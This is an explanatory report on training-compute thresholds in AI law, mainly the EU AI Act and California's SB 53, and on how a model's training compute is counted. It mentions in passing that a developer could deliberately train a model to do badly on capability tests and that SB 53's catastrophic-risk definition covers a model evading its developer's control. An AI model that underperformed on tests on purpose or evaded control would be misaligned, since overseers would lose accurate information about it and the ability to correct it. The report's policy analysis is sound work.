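# Training-compute thresholds in AI law: how they interact with scaling laws, and when a capable model falls below them

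## What a training-compute threshold is and why laws use one

A training-compute threshold is a number of arithmetic operations set in law. If training an AI model takes more operations than that, the law imposes extra duties on the developer or presumes that the model is risky. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 operations, and California's frontier-AI statute sets one ten times higher, at 10^26. Legislators use training compute as a proxy for capability because capability is much harder to measure, and models trained with more compute have generally been able to do more.

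Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that Meta released in July 2024, falls between the two thresholds. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical paper, reports that pre-training used 3.8 × 10^25 operations and describes the model's quality as comparable to that of OpenAI's GPT-4. That is nearly four times the European compute threshold and a little over a third of the Californian one. The AI Act therefore presumes that such a model has the "high-impact capabilities" that mark a systemic-risk model, while California's statute does not classify it as a frontier model.

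### What the number counts

A language model is a very large collection of numbers called parameters. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion of them, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens, which are words or fragments of words. During training, the model predicts each next token, and the training program adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. Training compute is the total number of additions and multiplications this takes, each counted as one floating-point operation, or FLOP. More parameters mean more arithmetic for each token, so training compute grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens.

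*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, at 175 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens and 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP. Llama 3.1 405B has 2.3 times as many parameters and was trained on 52 times as many tokens. The product of those ratios is about 120, which is also the ratio between the two models' training compute. That is a difference of about two orders of magnitude (factors of ten), or two steps in the exponent. This notation makes large gaps look small. A developer that has just reached 10^25 FLOP must use another nine times that amount to reach 10^26.

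In this report, FLOP always means a total number of operations. It is easy to confuse with chip speed, which manufacturers advertise in operations per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-review article, likens the total to the distance a car has travelled. An Nvidia A100, a chip common in AI training a few years ago, can perform at most 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At that rate, a thousand A100s would need about a year to reach 10^25 FLOP.

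In pre-training, the first and usually the largest stage of training, a model learns to predict text or other data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes pre-training runs that last weeks or months and use tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting model contains a lot of information about the world but does not yet behave like an assistant. Post-training is all later training of the same model. Developers fine-tune it on further examples, or apply reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people prefer or that a program can confirm as correct.

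Using a trained model is called inference. A single answer takes far less compute than a training run, but all the answers from a widely used model can together take several orders of magnitude more than the training run. Neither the AI Act nor California's statute counts the compute a developer uses to serve users.

### The case for compute

Lawmakers in other fields often use thresholds. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which an expert working group wrote to inform the state's policy, gives the example of US banks with $250 billion or more in assets, which face closer supervision because their failure could spread. An AI law needs a comparable quantity, and company size is a poor one. The working group observes that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI may be small by headcount, and that DeepSeek showed a small Chinese firm can build an influential model. A headcount rule could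 also cover a huge retailer that is only trying AI out.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) makes the fullest case for basing thresholds on compute. Its most important claim, which Heim and Koessler say is perhaps the most controversial, is that compute tracks capability. Researchers have fitted formulas, called scaling laws, in which a model's prediction error falls as training compute rises, and models with lower error tend to do better on practical tasks. More capable models can do more damage if misused. People also rely on them more, so their failures can do more harm.

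Compute is also a practical measure to use. A developer can easily calculate it from the model's design and the amount of data, or from records of chip use. It can also calculate compute before training starts, because developers work out how long a run will take before committing thousands of chips to it. This matters for duties that must begin early. For example, a rule that developers must protect a model from theft during training is of little use if they learn only afterwards that it applied to them.

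Outsiders can in principle check the figure too. Cloud companies know how many chips a customer rented and for how long, and they can report this without seeing the customer's data or the model's design. But according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), neither the EU regime nor the US executive order that preceded the state laws established an independent technical way to verify reported training compute.

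Training with more compute also costs more, so a threshold spares small developers. Heim and Koessler estimate that a 10^25 run costs about $7 million and a 10^26 run about $70 million. Those figures assume a low rental price for chips and cover only the final large run, not salaries or earlier experiments, so developing a model at either threshold costs more. Few start-ups or university groups can afford that. But the computation a dollar buys on machine-learning chips has doubled about every two years, so a fixed threshold gradually reaches smaller firms.

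Laws could instead regulate models based on tests of what they can do. Heim and Koessler compared the options in what they call a first-pass ranking, part of which follows.

| Measure | Correlation with risk | Ease of measurement | Difficulty of circumvention | Available before development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Medium | High | High | Yes |
| Capability tests | Medium to high | Medium | Low to medium | No |
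| Number of users | High for some risks, low for others | High | High | No |
| Risk estimates | High | Low | Medium | Yes |

Compute ranks first in every column except the most important one. Capability tests need a model that is at least partly trained, and small changes in the wording of a question can shift the scores. A failed test does not prove that the model lacks an ability, and a developer could deliberately train a model to do badly. A regulator that relied on tests alone would have to run them on every model to find the few that deserve attention.

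The "high" rating for difficulty of circumvention assumes a fixed architecture and training algorithm. Heim and Koessler argue that under this condition a developer cannot cut compute without losing capability, which is close to what scaling laws describe. But methods change, and they acknowledge that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given level of performance. They class this as natural progress, not circumvention. That seems right as a description of motive, but a regulator who wants to know which models are capable faces the same difficulty either way.

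### A first filter

Heim and Koessler call training compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. Compute correlates with prediction error, prediction error with capability, and capability with risk, but each correlation is loose. Risk also depends on who wants to misuse a model and how well society can defend itself, and no property of the training run measures either.

Some dangerous models need very little compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool. When researchers set it to look for the most toxic molecules instead of the least toxic, it proposed tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours, including known chemical agents. A threshold designed for large general-purpose models would not cover such a tool, so laws have to address it by other means.

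Heim and Koessler therefore argue that the threshold should only identify models that deserve a closer look. Crossing it should oblige the developer to notify the regulator, test the model and assess its risks. The safeguards the developer must keep should then depend on the results of that work rather than on the FLOP count. Heim and Koessler would accept requiring some precautions from the start, such as strong security, provided the developer can drop them if the model proves harmless.

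Stronger skeptics of compute thresholds reach nearly the same conclusion. The California working group advised against using training compute alone and concluded that, "if training compute thresholds are used at all", they may work best as a cheap initial screen. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) goes further and rejects the idea that training compute determines capability at the frontier, yet still keeps thresholds as a useful pre-screen. Disagreement remains about how much such a screen now misses.

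Missing a dangerous model is a more serious error for a compute threshold than catching a harmless one. If the threshold catches a harmless model, the developer pays for tests that turn out to be unnecessary, but the tests reveal the mistake. If it misses a dangerous model, the law doesn't trigger those tests and has no later stage that would reveal the mistake. A crude threshold is therefore easier to defend when it errs towards catching too many models. As methods improve, a threshold that once erred that way can stop doing so, even if the law stays the same.

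### The legal count and capability

A lawyer and an engineer can determine whether a model is below the threshold by adding up the operations that the statute includes, but someone has to test the model to find out whether it is less capable than the models above the threshold.

Meta's results suggest that a model below the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP can perform about as well on some benchmarks as a model above it. Alongside its 405-billion-parameter model, the company released a 70-billion-parameter version. If that model learned from the same amount of text as the larger one, its pre-training took about 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly two thirds of the threshold. Heim and Koessler list GPT-4 among the models that outside researchers estimate to be above 10^25. In the comparison in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, the 70B model scored 68.0 on a set of competition mathematics problems against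 64.5 for an early-2024 version of GPT-4, and 46.7 against 41.4 on graduate-level science questions. GPT-4 scored higher on a broad test of academic knowledge, 85.1 to 83.6, and on one of the two programming tests.

The same table also supports using compute as a proxy for capability. The 405B and 70B models came from the same developer and were trained with much the same methods, but the 405B model used more compute and did better on every benchmark listed. The relationship between compute and capability was looser across developers and years, enough for a model below the threshold to match one above it.

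Meta also used the large model to improve the smaller ones during post-training. Whether any of the large model's compute belongs in a smaller model's total depends on the counting rules, but the smaller model's test scores are the same either way.

Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025 gains have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models use more compute while they answer, although larger pre-training runs still help. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* warns that if this continues, a future model could be trained with a fraction of the threshold compute and still far exceed the capabilities the threshold was meant to catch. However, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* finds that models with more training compute still score higher when all are given equal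 compute for answering. These findings are compatible because training compute can still rank models well while the capability that corresponds to any particular number, such as 10^25, keeps rising.

Developers have commercial reasons to economise on compute even where no AI law applies, because it is one of their largest costs. They also want to limit the cost of serving users. Meta trained its smaller Llama models on far more text than would have made the most efficient use of the training budget, because extra training improves a small model without raising its running cost. A model falling below a threshold is therefore weak evidence that its developer meant to avoid regulation.

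Training compute has kept growing overall even as methods have become more efficient. Meta's flagship model took almost 50 times the compute of its predecessor, the largest Llama 2 model, and Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute for notable models has grown about fourfold a year since 2010. Developers use better methods partly to get more out of this growing compute and partly to get the same result with less, and the second use puts capable models under a fixed threshold.

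## Which laws set a threshold and what crossing it triggers

By December 2026 the European Union, South Korea and three US states (California, New York and Illinois) had enacted laws that impose duties based on training compute. The EU's strictest tier starts at 10^25 FLOP, and the other laws use 10^26. A model above the EU threshold is presumed to belong in the strictest tier, but its developer can contest this, and regulators can also place models below the threshold in that tier. California makes its threshold part of the definition of a regulated model, so the law does not cover models below it.

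| Instrument | Number (FLOP) | Status | Legal effect of the number | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | More than 10^25 | Duties apply since August 2025 | Presumption of high-impact capabilities | Notify the Commission, test the model, mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model |
| European Commission guidelines | More than 10^23 | Published July 2025 | Indicator that a model is general-purpose | Documentation, copyright policy, public summary of training content |
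| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 | In force since January 2026 | Part of the definition of a frontier model | Transparency and incident reports; large developers also publish and follow a safety framework |
| New York, RAISE Act | More than 10^26 | Amended version signed March 2026; takes effect January 2027 | Part of the definition | Close to California's, with faster incident reports |
| Illinois, SB 315 | More than 10^26 | Enacted 2026 | Part of the definition | Close to California's, plus independent audits |
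| South Korea, AI Basic Act and decree | At least 10^26 | In force since January 2026 | One of several conditions | Assess and mitigate risks, run a risk-management system, report to the ministry |

The American threshold of 10^26 operations comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order required developers to tell the federal government about training runs above that threshold and to share their safety-test results. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

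California's legislature had by then passed SB 1047, which combined a 10^26 threshold with a minimum training cost. The bill was more ambitious than any law now in force. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, it would have placed obligations on compute providers and auditors as well as developers, whereas SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply only to developers. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected, among other things, that a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller models might prove just as dangerous. He then convened the expert working group whose report led to SB 53, which kept the 10^26 threshold.

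### The European presumption

The AI Act regulates general-purpose models in two tiers. The lower tier covers every provider, the Act's term for a company that develops such a model and puts it on the EU market. Providers must keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The Act gives no compute figure for this tier, so the European Commission supplied one in its guidelines. The Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it generates text, images or video (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining frontier model*).

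The 10^23 threshold is low. GPT-3 passed it in 2020, and a thousand A100 chips running at their peak rate would reach it in about four days. It is also only an indicator of whether a model is general-purpose. A model trained solely to play chess is not general-purpose, however much compute its training used, and a model below the threshold can be general-purpose if it handles a wide enough range of tasks.

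The upper tier covers models with systemic risk, and the legal test is capability. Under Article 3(64), a model has high-impact capabilities if it is at least as capable as the most advanced general-purpose models. Article 51(2) presumes that a model has these capabilities once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, but this presumption can be rebutted.

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing 10^25 FLOP or learning that it will, so the two-week period can start while the model is still in training. With the notification, the provider may argue that, exceptionally, its model does not present systemic risks because of its particular characteristics. The provider has to make that case, and if the Commission rejects it, the model keeps its systemic-risk status.

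The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after a warning from its panel of independent scientists. This power is the main legal difference between the European and American thresholds. For example, a model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP that performs as well as the best available would meet the AI Act's definition of high-impact capabilities, but the presumption wouldn't apply to it. The Commission would generally have to act to bring it into the upper tier, whereas the provider of a model above the threshold must act to get out. Unless the Commission learns what the model can do and designates it, the developer is likely to treat it as an ordinary general-purpose model.

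The provider of a model with systemic-risk status must also evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, and assess and mitigate systemic risks. It must report serious incidents and protect the model and the hardware it runs on. Providers that release such a model under a free and open-source licence lose an exemption from some documentation duties. The Commission can fine providers for breaches, up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

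The presumption fits its own definition less well each year, because "the most advanced" models keep improving while the threshold stays at 10^25. Rijo cites the research group Epoch AI, which counted 33 publicly disclosed models from 12 developers at or above 10^25 by June 2025. The earliest was GPT-4, in March 2023. Few people would now put that version of GPT-4 among the most advanced models, though the presumption would still cover it. The "digital omnibus" that the Commission proposed in November 2025 was mainly about delaying the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems and would not change the 10^25 figure. Rijo's account, from October 2026, still gives that figure.

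### The Californian definition

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a foundation model is a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, counting any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the developer. A foundation model is one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many different tasks. Neither definition refers to how well the model performs. The bill has no procedure for arguing that a model above the threshold is harmless, and it does not let officials designate a model below the threshold as a frontier model.

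SB 53 uses the term "frontier model" to define its other central terms. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP is below the threshold, so even if it demonstrably helped someone make a biological weapon, it would pose no "catastrophic risk" in the sense that triggers SB 53's reporting duties.

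The legislators acknowledged this gap in the act's opening findings, which say that models "behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future and that further legislation may then be needed. The act also encourages developers to report safety incidents involving models below the line, but does not require them to. An earlier version of the bill was broader. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an official analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection written shortly before the bill passed, lists the changes the bill's author had made to answer opponents. He had excluded foundation models that do not meet the compute threshold and removed the Attorney General's power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers. Instead, a state department recommends changes to the legislature each year.

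SB 53's whistleblower protection is wider because the definition of catastrophic risk it uses refers to any foundation model, not only to frontier models. An employee responsible for safety at a frontier developer is therefore legally protected against retaliation for reporting a danger from one of the company's smaller models. The provision does not cover staff at a firm whose models all fall below 10^26, because that firm is not a frontier developer.

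A definition of this kind gives developers certainty because they don't have to wait for an official to judge what a model can do. The act also covers a company that has only begun training, if it intends to use enough compute to cross the threshold. California's definition is easier to apply than the EU's capability standard, but if an efficient model below the threshold turns out to be dangerous, the state can respond only by changing the law.

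### Duties that depend on the developer

SB 53 sets one threshold for a model's training compute and another for its developer's revenue. A model above the compute threshold is a frontier model, and anyone who trains one is a frontier developer. A frontier developer becomes a large frontier developer, with many more duties, if it and its affiliates had combined gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

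Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. The basic report only has to include a website, a way to contact the developer, the release date, the supported languages and types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions. Frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must inform a suitable authority within 24 hours. They may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or retaliate against safety staff who report dangers.

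Only large frontier developers must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework describes how the company decides whether a model has capabilities that could cause a catastrophe, what it does about them, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects the model from theft. The company must review the framework every year and publish its reasons for any material change. Its transparency reports must summarise its risk assessments. It must also send the state, normally every three months, a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally.

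The act's civil penalties, up to $1 million per violation, apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller company that fails to publish its transparency report breaks the law but faces no fine under that provision.

Two hypothetical companies show how the compute and revenue tests combine. A start-up with $40 million in revenue trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Under California's SB 53, it must produce the basic report and the incident reports, but not a safety framework. A corporation with $50 billion in revenue whose largest model used 6 × 10^25 FLOP has no duties under SB 53, however capable its models are, because the revenue test applies only to companies that have crossed the compute threshold. In the EU, both companies would have a model presumed to pose systemic risk and would have the same duties, because the presumption in Article 51 does not depend on revenue.

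The framework a large developer must publish covers only its frontier models. If the same company sells a smaller model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, the act does not require the company to assess that model for catastrophic risk, even if it outperforms the company's flagship from a year earlier.

### New York, Illinois and South Korea

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the California, New York and Illinois laws as measures based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York's RAISE Act differed more from California's SB 53 when the legislature first passed it. The amended version, which Governor Hochul signed in March 2026, adopts SB 53's 10^26 compute threshold and $500 million revenue test, as Rijo notes.

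The remaining differences are mostly in enforcement. The Future of Privacy Forum's June 2026 comparison, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, found that New York and Illinois give developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California gives them 15 days. Both New York and Illinois allow penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations and require large developers to keep ownership and business details on file with the state. Illinois also requires large developers to undergo independent audits, a requirement that California's legislators had removed from SB 53. These differences don't change which models the laws cover, and a model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP is outside all three.

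South Korea's AI Basic Act imposes safety duties on AI systems whose cumulative training compute reaches a level set by presidential decree. The decree sets that level at 10^26 and adds conditions about how advanced the system's technology is and how seriously it could affect people's lives, safety and basic rights. A company whose system reaches the threshold and also meets these conditions must identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout the system's life, maintain a way of monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and report the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The government has promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes fines under the act.

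South Korea's extra conditions can exempt a harmless system above 10^26 from the duties, much as the EU's rebuttal procedure can, but they cannot extend the duties to a dangerous system below that threshold. Of the laws in the table, only the AI Act lets a regulator apply the strictest duties to a model below its compute threshold.

### The federal drafts

Congress has not enacted a threshold of its own. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* is a House discussion draft by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It copies California's 10^26 definition almost word for word, but a company counts as a frontier developer only if its revenue also exceeds $50 million. Large developers would have to hire a licensed independent organisation to audit them and judge whether their precautions are adequate. The Office of Representative Jay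 Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary* puts the maximum fine at $1 million per day.

For three years, the draft would also override state laws that specifically regulate AI model development. States could still enforce generally applicable laws, common-law claims and rules on how people use or deploy AI. The Future of Privacy Forum expects the override to affect the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws most, but warns that many state laws do not clearly separate development from deployment. If the clause displaces SB 53, a company with less than $50 million in revenue that trains a model above 10^26 FLOP would lose its duties under that law and gain no federal ones.

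Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced a narrower bill in July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) also sets its compute threshold at 10^26, which the posted text misprints as "10✖26". It drops the $50 million floor for frontier developers and sorts the bigger companies into "large" and "very large" by revenue and development spending. Large developers would publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly compliance audit, and licensed organisations would assess the very large ones. The bill would let a Commerce Department official raise the compute threshold by regulation but not lower it. The official would have to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, which is odd because better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold.

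Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reported in December that nobody had formally introduced the wider draft. It also describes new California bills that would go well beyond SB 53, including one that would let the state suspend a model's training, use or release. The draft's clause on state law could conflict with some of these bills.

### The dispute over 10^25

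Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, supported SB 53 and its 10^26 FLOP threshold in 2025, then proposed a lower threshold in June 2026. Its policy framework (Anthropic, 2026) would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Anthropic bases this scope on its current understanding of how much training a potentially dangerous model requires. It says this amount may fall over time, in which case a capability threshold might make sense.

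Covered developers would test for four kinds of risk: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. They would publish a risk report at least every six months and engage an independent evaluator. Anthropic also sets out ways for a government agency to block or restrict a model that poses a significant risk of catastrophe. In June, it held that Congress should override state law only if it enacts a federal regime at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures, and then only for the specific functions that regime covers.

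In October the news site Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026) reported that the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) quotes an Anthropic spokesperson who described the bill as representing the June framework. Safety advocates objected that the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that the company agreed to revise it.

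David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected instead that the draft would cover too many companies. In a post that 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces in part, he asked whether 10^25 FLOP was still the frontier. He wrote that some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that the bill as drafted would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and damage start-ups. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his 30 November argument that the threshold is about a hundredth of the roughly 10^27 FLOP of leading models, and that rich laboratories can absorb compliance costs more easily than their smaller rivals.

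Sacks is right that 10^25 no longer marks the frontier. Heim and Koessler estimate that the final training run at that scale costs about $7 million, which a well-funded start-up could afford. A law that used the number alone would cover many companies far behind the leading laboratories.

But Anthropic's framework also considers a company's finances. It exempts a start-up that earns less than $500 million from AI and spends less than $1 billion on research, whatever it trains. If the bill keeps that test, as the spokesperson's description implies, the objection is weak for start-ups today but stronger for the future, which may be what Sacks meant by "eventually". Anthropic would adjust the revenue figure for inflation but not for the growth of the AI industry, so more companies would exceed it as the market expands, including some that only train models well behind the best.

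For companies above the financial line, the choice between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP determines which models can bring them under the law. A 10^25 threshold would cover such a company if it trained a highly capable model with, for example, 5 × 10^25 FLOP, but no current state law would. Neither threshold would cover a small company that trained the same model, because the financial test in Anthropic's proposal would exclude it and its model would not count as a frontier model under SB 53.

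## How a model's training compute is counted

Developers usually estimate training compute instead of measuring it directly. They can work out the number of operations from the model's design and the amount of training data, or they can multiply the number of chips by how long they ran and how fast they worked. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) let a developer use either method. The results can differ by a factor of two, which can change whether a model close to a threshold falls above or below it.

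### Counting operations

The usual formula is C ≈ 6ND, where C is the training compute, N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and D is the number of training tokens.

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. In the forward pass, the model processes a token and predicts the next one. Each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition, so a model with N parameters performs about 2N operations. In the backward pass, the training program works out how to reduce the error by calculating how it depends on each parameter and on the signals between the model's layers. It needs the second calculation to carry the correction back to earlier layers. Each calculation takes about as many operations as the forward pass, so the backward pass adds about 4N, bringing the total to about 6N operations per token.

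For Llama 3.1 405B, the sum is:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

This matches the total that Meta published in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*. The formula leaves out some of the computation for attention, the mechanism that relates each token to the others in a passage, and the omitted computation grows with the length of the passage. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) examined the omission in *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, an external study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. A more detailed calculation for the same Llama model gave 4.06 × 10^25, so the simple formula was only about 6% too low. Meta trained the model mostly on passages of about 8,000 tokens, but a developer that trained mainly on passages of more than 100,000 tokens would need the more detailed calculation.

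### Active and total parameters

Llama 3.1 405B is a dense model, which means that it uses all its parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model contains many smaller networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a model of this kind from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It has 671 billion parameters but activates only 37 billion for each token, and DeepSeek pre-trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The choice of N changes the answer by a factor of 18:

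- With active parameters: 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP
- With total parameters: 6 × (671 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP

The lower figure is a third of the European threshold, and the higher one is six times it. The lower figure is correct because the thresholds are defined by the number of operations, and an inactive expert performs none. Erben and colleagues count only active parameters, as does *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data that estimates the compute of a dozen small models.

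The general rule in the Commission's annex on counting is to multiply the number of passes by the operations in each pass. For a mixture-of-experts model, this gives the figure based on active parameters. The annex also gives the formula 6PD, where P is the total number of parameters, but only as a shortcut for some dense language models.

A developer can add experts to a model, giving it more room to store what it learns, while adding almost nothing to the training compute counted toward the legal thresholds. In DeepSeek's own tests, DeepSeek-V3 performed comparably to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two leading models of the time, on a series of standard benchmarks.

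### Counting chip time

The hardware method uses a different formula:

C = number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that it achieves in practice. Erben and colleagues put it at 20% to 60% for language-model training, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or the results of earlier calculations.

DeepSeek reports 2.664 million chip-hours for pre-training, or about 9.6 × 10^9 chip-seconds. It used Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with the same peak speed of about 989 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. Running at that speed without interruption, the chips would have performed 9.5 × 10^24 operations. The other method's estimate of 3.3 × 10^24 operations implies a utilisation of about 35%, which is ordinary.

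Someone who knew only the chip-hours would have to guess the utilisation. They would also have to choose a peak speed, because DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which these chips process about twice as fast.

| Estimate for DeepSeek-V3's pre-training | FLOP |
|---|---|
| 6ND with active parameters | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Chip time, 16-bit peak speed, 20% to 60% utilisation | 1.9 × 10^24 to 5.7 × 10^24 |
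| Chip time, 8-bit peak speed, 20% to 60% utilisation | 3.8 × 10^24 to 1.1 × 10^25 |

The top of the last range is above the European threshold. That figure is unlikely, because it would mean the chips did more than three times the computation that the model's design and data required. Still, it shows that chip-hours alone may not be enough to determine whether a model is above the threshold.

Developers know their own utilisation, so their estimates should agree more closely. Erben and colleagues compared the methods for 23 models whose developers had published the necessary details, and found that the results differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. Earlier work they cite found differences of up to about a factor of two, even where researchers had to guess some inputs.

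One of the Commission's own examples looks much further off. The annex estimates 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP for an unnamed language model with 1 billion parameters, from 370,000 hours on H100 chips and an assumed utilisation of 50%. Under 6ND, a model of that size would need about 108 trillion training tokens to reach this figure, three times as many as any other model in the annex. Probably either the real utilisation was much lower or the chip-hours included work besides training the model. The Commission used this and seven other examples to support its 10^23 threshold for general-purpose models.

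The methods can also give different totals when a training program saves memory by discarding some intermediate results of the forward pass and recomputing them during the backward pass. Repeating the whole forward pass would raise the compute from 6N to 8N operations per token. The Commission lets developers leave this recomputation out, but an estimate from chip activity may include it.

### What each law adds

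The laws count the compute used in training stages after pre-training. These stages added less than 5% to DeepSeek's pre-training chip-hours, but they may add a much larger share for other models.

The AI Act's 10^25 threshold applies to the "cumulative" compute used for training. Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, extends this to "activities and methods that are intended to enhance the capabilities of the model" before deployment. Its examples are pre-training, generating synthetic data and fine-tuning. The European Commission reads this to mean that developers should generally count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, and it lists exceptions. For the lower threshold of 10^23, it counts only compute that contributes directly to changes in the model's parameters.

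California's SB 53 has a shorter rule. The total includes compute for the original training run, any later training by the developer, and any other "material modifications" the developer makes to an earlier foundation model.

| Compute used for | EU, 10^25 threshold | California, SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Counted | Counted |
| Later training by the same developer | Counted | Counted |
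| Generating synthetic data that stays private | Counted, including discarded samples | Not specified |
| Generating synthetic data that is public | Not counted | Not specified |
| Experiments that only teach the researchers something | Not counted | Not specified |
| Testing the finished model for weaknesses | Not counted | Not specified |
| Training a separate teacher or reward model | Not counted | Not specified |
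| Permitted error in the estimate | 30% | None stated |

Later training can turn an existing model into a frontier model under SB 53. If a company pre-trains a model with 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP and then uses another 6 × 10^24 on reinforcement learning, the total is 1.01 × 10^26, which is above the threshold. Different rules apply in the EU when another company does the later training.

Under the Commission's 30% margin, a developer could honestly report 8 × 10^24 FLOP for a model whose true total was 1.04 × 10^25. The developer must document its method and assumptions but doesn't have to use both methods. Erben and colleagues would require both and take the geometric mean of the two estimates (the square root of their product). They would also let developers skip detailed tracking of minor operations that make up less than 20% of the total, unless the regulator asked about a particular technique.

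The guidelines show how the Commission interprets the Act and intends to enforce it, but they do not bind developers or the EU's Court of Justice. The "digital omnibus" became law in July 2026, and none of the changes listed in Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) affects how developers count compute.

### Synthetic data

Synthetic data is training material that a model has generated, such as worked solutions to mathematics problems. Developers often generate many samples and keep only the best. In the Commission's example, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on 10 must count the compute for generating all 100.

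This rule can add more to the total than training on the data does. Generating a token takes only a forward pass, or about 2N operations, while training on it takes 6N. If the generating model is the same size as the model being trained and the developer keeps one sample in ten, each token it keeps takes 20N operations to generate and 6N to train on. For a model with 100 billion active parameters trained on 1 trillion such tokens, training takes 6 × 10^23 FLOP and generation takes 2 × 10^24. Together they come to about a quarter of the European threshold. Using 6ND alone would leave out the generation compute, which is most of that total.

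Erben and colleagues would not count the compute used to generate synthetic data. They regard synthetic data as more like an ordinary dataset, because a developer can store it, sell it or reuse it to train another model. They also doubt that anyone can count this compute consistently. The same training example might be the best of 10 attempts at one company and the best of 100 at another. UltraFeedback, a public collection of model answers with ratings, drew on 17 models, and the developers of many of them have not disclosed how much compute they used. But Erben and colleagues acknowledge that Recital 111 names synthetic data generation, and the Commission's approach is closer to that text.

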